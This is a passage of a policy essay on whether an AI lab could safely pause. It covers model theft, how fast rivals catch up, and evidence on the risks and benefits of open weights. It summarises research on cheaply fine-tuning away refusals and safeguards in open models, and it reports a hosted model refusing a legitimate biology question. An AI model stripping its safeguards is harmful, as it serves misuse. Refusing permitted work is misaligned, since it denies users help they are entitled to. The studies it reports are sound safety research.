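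An American laboratory also can't limit its hiring to people it considers low risk. The Star reports that federal and California law forbids OpenAI to reject applicants because of their nationality, and policy researchers think that excluding foreign researchers would slow American AI considerably.

The consequences of theft have also grown. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that a thief who got the company's latest technology probably could not do great harm to society. By 2026 Anthropic was refusing to give Claude Mythos to customers it had not vetted.

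There may have been more thefts than are publicly known. OpenAI kept the intrusion into its systems from the public for more than a year, although it thought the culprit was a lone individual, and an intelligence service that stole a model's weights would try to keep the owner from finding out. A developer could therefore wrongly believe during a pause that it had the only copy of its model.

### How long it took others to match GPT-3

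Even perfect security would not stop a rival from building an equivalent system. Ben Cottier's 2022 study of nine models for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examined how long this took after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first equally good model offered to the public for download was Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replication published in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

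Meta's replication of GPT-3 cost far less than the original. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $1.7 million, against $12 million for GPT-3, though the GPT-3 figure could be from $5 million to $33 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $6 million for Meta and $49 million for OpenAI. Meta's core team had 11 people, and OpenAI's had 25. Replicating a model costs less partly because hardware improves and partly because the first developer has already found out what works.

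Those savings did not make replication quick. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) concluded that the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the necessary skills. Before OPT-175B was released, most organisations that obtained a model like GPT-3 did so through what he called incremental research, making small changes to published methods and keeping the resulting weights. After the release, people could download a model of this kind.

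DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year before describing it in December 2021, and OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper for a shorter time. Cottier thought it likely that both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models. Gopher is also an example of how misleading public information can be, since outsiders could not have known during that year that DeepMind had overtaken GPT-3.

### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

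On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, along with a paper on how it had trained it. R1 came out 130 days after the o1 preview, and Raschka gets the same figure for R1 from test scores.

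The length of the gap depends on which releases are compared. The full version of o1 came out on 5 December, 46 days before R1. DeepSeek had made an early version of its model available to the public on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI's preview. The interval that would matter for a pause is the time between OpenAI's researchers first having a working system and DeepSeek's researchers having one, and none of these intervals measures that.

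Whichever dates one chooses, DeepSeek took months to match o1, while Meta took nearly two years to match GPT-3. DeepSeek had less to build, because it already had a capable language model and could add reasoning through further training. It also did more than imitate o1, since R1 was about thirty times cheaper to use, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### The gap between open and closed models

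Most current measurements count the time between an open model and the first closed model to score as well on a set of tests. Raschka does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

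A gap measured like this grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling hosted access to the model since 23 October, so the company needed at most 52 days to match Fable 5.1. The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship.

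On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the frontier between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. It uses a separate index, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the gap was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

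| Measurement | Tasks | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

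In December AISI tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had published the weights about five months after that release, so the gap in cybersecurity had hardly changed since July.

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If makers of open models do this more than other developers, the headline gaps understate how far behind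 open models are.

Old tests also hide progress. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* rescales scores so that the best result in each period counts as 100. On that scale, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had released o1 preview three months earlier, and tests chosen for the previous generation of models could not measure most of its improvements.

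### The routes by which rivals catch up

We cannot tell from a three-month lag how the follower caught up. Published papers were the obvious route in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in enough detail for Meta to attempt a copy. Since GPT-4 in 2023, the leading American companies have published much less about their methods. If papers had been the main route, the gap should have widened, yet open models now follow within months. More companies have the money, hardware and experienced staff to try, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish methods that others can use. A leading laboratory that stopped publishing therefore could not count on regaining the two-year lead that GPT-3 had over open models.

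Researchers take some of those methods with them when they change employers. At the end of 2020 several of the researchers who had built GPT-3 left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which didn't need to reconstruct the model from a paper. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can forbid departing engineers to take documents, as in the case of Google's former employee, but it can't make them forget which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months.

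Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. In an early example, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them to make Alpaca, at a total cost of less than $600. They thought Alpaca behaved much like OpenAI's model. They soon took their public version down, partly because it gave false information, so Alpaca may have picked up the original's style more easily than its accuracy.

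Governments now treat distillation as a form of theft. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of doing it on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of DeepSeek's R1 model came from OpenAI's outputs and how much from DeepSeek's own work. The reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model would have been hard to copy this way because it was hidden.

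Distillation matters to the pause argument because it requires only hosted access to a model. A developer that keeps its weights secret but sells access to the public still supplies rivals with training material. It can cut off that supply by keeping the model internal, which a developer pausing over safety would presumably do anyway. Open models may therefore catch up quickly partly because the closed ones are on sale, and rivals might take longer to match a model they could not use.

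Theft has made no such visible difference. None of the four incidents gave a competitor the weights of a leading closed model, although outsiders might mistake a successful theft by a state for unusually fast progress.

Secrecy can't prevent independent discovery. DeepMind had the money and staff to train Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, and it may already have been working on large models. Laboratories that hire from the same universities and read the same earlier research tend to try similar ideas at around the same time. An announcement speeds this up even if it doesn't describe a method. OpenAI's release of o1 probably did so by showing that training a model to reason was worth the expense.

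### How far hardware limits the use of open knowledge

Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, and it may be becoming an obstacle again for Chinese developers. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those shares exaggerate the difference in computing power between the two countries' companies, because Chinese laboratories have rented Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres.

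A US rule targeting this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to roughly double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

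Suppose that Moonshot's next model again arrives 64 days behind the closed frontier, and that nobody else releases a better open model in the meantime. Just before the new model came out, the gap would reach about eight months if releases were six months apart, or fourteen months if they were a year apart. These figures could be too low, because a company with less hardware would probably be further behind on the day of release, or too high, because DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai might release a better open model first, though the same rule applies to them.

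The rule has been in effect for only a few weeks, and Moonshot has an interest in getting the restrictions lifted. But its forecast fits the history of GPT-3. Moonshot's engineers already know how to build a model close to the frontier, and they expect the next one to take longer because they will have fewer chips.

Hardware cannot fully explain the present gaps. Amazon has far more access to advanced chips than Moonshot, yet its open model is nearly twice as far behind. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, so the strongest open American model reflects what a company was willing to release as much as what it could build.

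Chip limits also do less to stop people from using a model than from training one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. So a capability that only a few companies can afford to create may be running on home computers about a year later. A careful leader would need to finish its safety work and persuade others to adopt it before then.

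### Whether the gaps leave time for a pause

If open models are three months behind, they would catch up halfway through Bostrom's six-month pause. In cybersecurity, where the gap is six or seven months by Barry's measure, the developer would finish the pause just in time. In either case, open models would catch up well before the end of a pause of one or two years.

A company deciding whether to pause, though, usually has closer competitors than the best open model. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (which scored 155.3) and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) on 5 February 2026, and Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) two weeks later. Each score is uncertain by several points. On that evidence, none of the three companies could have paused for even a month without risking its place, whatever the Chinese laboratories were doing, and American chip rules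 do not protect the three from one another.

The gaps were also measured among companies that were all moving as fast as they could and selling most of what they made. If a leader stopped releasing models, its followers would lose outputs to distil and news about what works, so they might take longer to catch up than the past gaps suggest. They might also speed up if they heard that the leader had stopped.

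Unreleased models make the true gap even harder to know. Suppose a leader holds each model back for six months, the middle of the range Kokotajlo guessed, and a follower releases its own after one month. If the public versions appear three months apart, the follower was really eight months behind, long enough for Bostrom's pause. If the follower also waited six months, it was only three months behind.

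Outsiders cannot tell these situations apart, and even the leader knows only what it has held back itself. In August, Anthropic knew about its unreleased Model 2 but had no comparable knowledge of what OpenAI, Google or Moonshot had decided not to announce.

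## Tests of what people can do with released models

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put this idea at the centre of the debate about downloadable weights. They pointed out that an open model can describe dangerous viruses accurately, but so can public websites. A test that measures only whether a model gives dangerous answers will therefore exaggerate the risk. To measure marginal risk, researchers need a comparison group that has all the same resources except the model.

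Kapoor's group proposed six questions for anyone who warns about open models: who would misuse the model and how, how large the danger already is, what defences exist, what evidence there is that open models make things worse, how easily people could defend themselves against the added danger, and what remains uncertain. The group looked at seven studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found that six left some of these questions partly or wholly unanswered. The six studies could still be right, but they did not show that open models had increased the danger.

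The group worked through two examples. In early 2024 it thought open models added little to the risk that attackers would find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images with photo-editing software for years, but doing so took skill. Open image models let people without that skill make them on an ordinary laptop or phone, and users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Several incidents had already clearly harmed victims. Companies that host image generators can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get around the restrictions.

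The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what people already have.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

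OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models and with its own closed model o3. It had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four more biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. It was worse than o3 at hacking, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

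According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both areas. OpenAI then released the original model.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published enough detail for outsiders to see where the test might be wrong. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But a determined attacker might have got further than they did, because they used fairly simple tools and small sets of training examples, and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

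The result also went out of date quickly, since by late 2026 open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro were far better at hacking.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could make open models very dangerous even if each release added little risk. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one, the chance after ten releases would be 2.6 times what it was, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference. They therefore wanted developers to consider the total danger as well as the risk each release adds.

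### How cheaply people can remove safeguards

Wallace's team reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero without making the model noticeably less capable. Many users would not have to do this themselves, because others have posted versions of popular open models that no longer refuse.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed safeguards that developers add after a model's main training, and reported that several hundred steps of retraining or fewer consistently undid them. Their own longest attacks took 10,000 steps, or about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At that speed, 500 steps would take under an hour and cost about $7 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. Their models were small, so retraining a leading open model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of developing one.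 Some safeguards also disappeared when the researchers retrained a model on harmless text, so a company could accidentally remove them while adapting the model to its own documents.

Developers of hosted models can add an extra layer of protection by running classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and block dangerous ones (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). These safeguards have sometimes failed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of novices given access to hosted models in 2025 reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm. The weaker a developer's hosted safeguards are, the less marginal risk it adds by releasing the weights, although it can strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model later.

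### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model might be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Even a more selective filter, which used a second program to check suspicious documents, took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on tests of knowledge about biological threats, but just as well on unrelated tests.

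The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by retraining them for 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this better than models with other safeguards, but they could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

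Filtering training data has to be thorough to have an effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues could not detect that this made gpt-oss any worse at biology.

In October 2026 a second group challenged the finding that filtering makes retraining slow. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, took two of the models that O'Brien's group had published and retrained them for 293 steps. They also retrained a copy of the filtered model after a cheap adjustment that did not change its answers:

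| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the adjustment | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rosati and colleagues concluded that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining. They show mathematically that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that recovering it will be slow. Their experiment is less conclusive, because the retrained filtered model matched the unfiltered one only on questions it had trained on. On new questions, which test knowledge better, it was six points behind, though this difference is uncertain because there were only three runs of each model.

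In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered documents out of the training data, then periodically used some of them throughout training to make the model worse at predicting such text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed three times as much text as it did with filtering alone. Their largest, with about a billion, needed twenty times as much.

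Twenty times as much text was still only about two million tokens, which is roughly the length of fifteen books and about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. If the multiple keeps rising with model size, the method could be valuable for leading models, which are hundreds of times larger, but nobody has tried it at that scale.

Even a successful filter cannot protect against someone who has the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models that work with proteins instead of words. Filtering made them worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, but after researchers retrained one on the withheld data, they could no longer measure a gap in performance. For both proteins and medicine, the protection depends on attackers not finding suitable text or data, and much of the relevant biology is in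 published papers.

### The trial with 153 novices

A model that answers questions well may still be little help in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by an organiser of the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial was meant to test whether novices could use such help to do practical work.

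Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

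The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
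| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). But with only nine successes, the trial could not estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

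Other results slightly favour the models. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the advantage in growing cells narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the estimated average improvement was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

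A later analysis suggests that the models' mistakes held participants back as much as poor lab technique did. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied the chat records and notebooks of the group with AI. The original study had counted 56 participants as ordering the right DNA pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) assembled the DNA correctly. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

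If all 60 participants who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, but better advice could clearly still have made a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

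The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. The participants did most of their work with models released before August 2025, and today's best downloadable models are far more capable. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with these newer models.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects when novices worked only on a computer. In tests of biology that could be used for harm, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that included an expert comparison. The study was smaller, with 10 people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming tasks. Together with the laboratory trial, it suggests that in mid-2025 models made it much easier for novices to work out what to do but gave them little help with the laboratory work itself.

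Biologists disagree about how long the need for laboratory skill will protect people from misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways of causing harm need only basic laboratory skills. Automation may also reduce the skill required. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the chemicals and deal with some breakdowns. Its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

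None of these trials compared open models with hosted ones. Hong's group used hosted models with their classifiers switched off, which is similar to using an equally capable open model. The result is a rough estimate of what such a model would have added to internet access in 2025. To isolate the marginal risk of releasing the weights, a trial would need a third group using the same model with its normal hosted safeguards.

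### What outsiders have learned from open models

Kapoor and colleagues listed several benefits of open weights, including more innovation, less concentration of power and better research. They argued for these benefits and did not measure them. Some of the studies above give a more direct test, because it is possible to ask whether the researchers could have done the same work through hosted access:

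| Work | What the researchers needed | Would hosted access have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues' challenge to data filtering | The weights of a filtered and an unfiltered model | No |
| Glarou and Jaggi's training method | Public text, and control of training from the start | No |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Leading models with their classifiers switched off | Yes, if developers agreed to switch them off |
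| Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study | Several leading models | Yes |

The work by Rosati's group shows the clearest benefit of releasing models. O'Brien and colleagues had made a safety claim that other developers might have relied on, and had published their models so that others could study them. Rosati's group could then change the weights, retrain the models and find a weakness in the claim. If a company had offered the same models only through an app, it would have had to let outsiders alter its copies or run the experiment for them. But these were small research models that added almost nothing to anyone's ability to cause harm. Their usefulness is a good reason to publish models built for research, and a weaker reason to publish a company's most capable model.

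Weights alone are also not enough for some research. Kapoor's group noted that researchers need the training data to find out whether a model picked up a bias from it or made that bias worse, and that most developers of open models keep this data private. With the weights, though, researchers can repeat an experiment even after the developer has retired the model.

Safeguards on hosted models can also obstruct legitimate work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for removing human cells from medical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A colleague who specialises in the subject scored the best reports from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 85%, and scored an older Claude model that answered at 75%. One question scored by one judge is too little evidence to show which models are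 better. The researcher also used the open models through a hosting service rather than downloading them, so the benefit came from their weaker restrictions. A developer could offer verified biologists weaker restrictions without releasing its weights.

### Why these tests say little about self-improvement

None of these experiments involved a system that can improve itself. OpenAI's safety policy covers self-improvement along with biology and hacking, but Wallace and colleagues left it out of their malicious training because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level and a little more training was unlikely to bring it close. That judgement was reasonable in August 2025, but it would be much harder to defend for a model as capable as the AI agents that now complete many of OpenAI's research tasks without help. Kapoor and colleagues set aside the possibility of an AI takeover as speculative.

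Researchers could measure part of the danger before a release by giving two similar teams the same hardware in a sealed laboratory and asking both to improve a small model. One team would use the system the developer was considering releasing, and the other would use the best system already public. The difference in their progress would show how much the release might speed up other people's research.

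It would not show whether any of those people would go ahead without safeguards. The novice trial could compare averages because each participant could do only limited damage. In the pause argument, one careless holder is enough, so an average over 77 people, or even 7,000, could miss that person.

The comparison would also be different for a self-improving system. OpenAI could argue that releasing gpt-oss added little risk because several open models were already nearly as good. If one laboratory had the only self-improving system, releasing it would create almost all the risk of someone else running one. The risk added by release would fall only when another group built its own system, and by then the first laboratory would have lost its option to pause, whether or not it had released anything.

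## What researchers say and what companies disclose

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked machine learning researchers what their field should publish. They ran the survey in September and October 2019, before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people who had presented papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

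In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly, 39% somewhat) that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethical implications before publishing, so a researcher could support it and still expect nearly every paper to appear.

The majority is also less certain than it looks, because five out of six of the researchers contacted did not reply. If fewer than about 48% of those who did not reply favoured review, then most of the researchers contacted did not favour it. Zhang's team saw no worrying sign of bias in who answered, though respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities.

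The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of the seven parts, choosing from six answers that ranged from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". 84% chose the strictest answer for a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% chose it for the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed account of their methods. They thought the field should encourage researchers to share code, training data and trained models, but not require it.

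Respondents also rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored above 2 and the European Union 1.98. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored fairly well for companies. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey. These researchers would therefore have been hard to persuade that the military should guard the code of a powerful AI.

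NeurIPS began requiring a statement of possible impacts with every paper submitted to its 2020 conference, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

The answers are now seven years old and concern machine learning research in general, so they do not show what respondents would have wanted for a self-improving AI, or what researchers want today. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) is more recent but covers a different kind of openness, whether conferences should make their reviews of papers public. Between 85% and 90% of respondents favoured partly or fully open policies, but only 25% to 40% favoured fully open ones, depending on the policy. In a 2013 survey, 80% had preferred a fully open policy to a closed one. That survey offered no middle option, so the drop may mean only that many people prefer a compromise when one is available.

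### Papers from companies

In the 2019 survey, researchers in companies and universities gave similar answers about sharing. But *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that they publish code for different reasons. Academics mostly do it to get a paper published. Industry researchers do it to build their own credibility and make money for their employer, which gives the employer a reason to stop releasing code when it becomes more valuable as a secret.

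Companies' share of published research has fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, but that the share then fell by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers the years up to 2024, found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has dropped since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their work better than before. One explanation the paper offers is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, so they lose little by including the code and data.

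In a study posted online in July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team looked for papers from AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. The study covers all 317 that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis studies how science is done. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that the blood-testing company Theranos, later exposed as fraudulent, had almost no peer-reviewed research.

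Xu (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") that the team counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints (papers posted before peer review). It included a paper only if the first or corresponding author was from the company, which usually indicates a leading role. This rule excludes university-led papers on which a company scientist only helped.

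The team found 2,077 publications: 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more papers that met the rule. Together the unicorns produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025.

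Ioannidis finds it contradictory that companies said to be transforming science leave no scientific record that others could use to check their claims. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face replied that start-ups move faster than academic journals and often announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or data. The study did not track these. Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

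The objection is fair, particularly for the leading companies. A company could release a model's weights and a long technical report and still appear in the study as having published nothing, if it never posted the report as a paper. The study also leaves out Google and Meta because it covers only private companies. It is better evidence about disclosure by the many smaller start-ups that make scientific claims than about disclosure by the leading developers.

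Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said AI companies keep quiet about their advances because they usually gain little commercially by revealing them. A drug company, by contrast, can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta added that Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models has become a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for them.

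### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit that includes weights, code and technical reports, comes closer to what Ghosh wanted. It scored thirteen companies on what they disclosed about their leading models as of May 2025, giving one point for each of 100 items disclosed adequately. Of these items, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data, computing power and code), 30 the model and its risks, and 36 its use after release.

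Two members of the team scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company made. Seven of the 23 companies the team approached wrote their own reports, down from fourteen the year before. The team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. One company that declined said its staff were too busy.

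The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The scores alone do not establish the decline that Stanford announced in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), because the team had replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. It had also scored some companies for the first time, including two of the lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney.

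Some companies have stopped disclosing information they used to publish, which is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. About half the companies now describe the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than before.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden uses | 13 |
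| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| How it protects the weights from theft | 8 |
| The level of risk it would consider too high | 7 |
| The weights | 5 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Code with which others can train and run the model | 1 |
| How far its test questions overlap with its training data | 0 |

IBM was the only company to release the code, and its overall score of 95 was the highest in the Index's history. The other four companies that released weights withheld at least part of the code needed to reproduce them.

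Being open about a model and being open about its dangers turn out to be quite different habits. The percentages below are shares of the points available on each subject:

| Company | Weights released? | Facts about the model, such as its size and design | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | No | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | Yes | 75% | 20% | 0% |
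| DeepSeek | Yes | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Yes | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | Yes | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Alibaba let people download and examine its model but earned no points for disclosing the model's risks. Anthropic and OpenAI did not release their models but told the public much more about the dangers. IBM released its model and disclosed its risks, but the model was far less capable than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so IBM had less to lose by sharing the details.

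Even companies that report risks rarely let others check the results. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk test. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have a commercial reason to advertise a model's abilities, while publishing its risks may expose them to lawsuits.

Eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan's team thinks a company can earn the point for this disclosure with little or no loss of security. These descriptions also help outsiders judge whether a developer could keep a system to itself during a pause.

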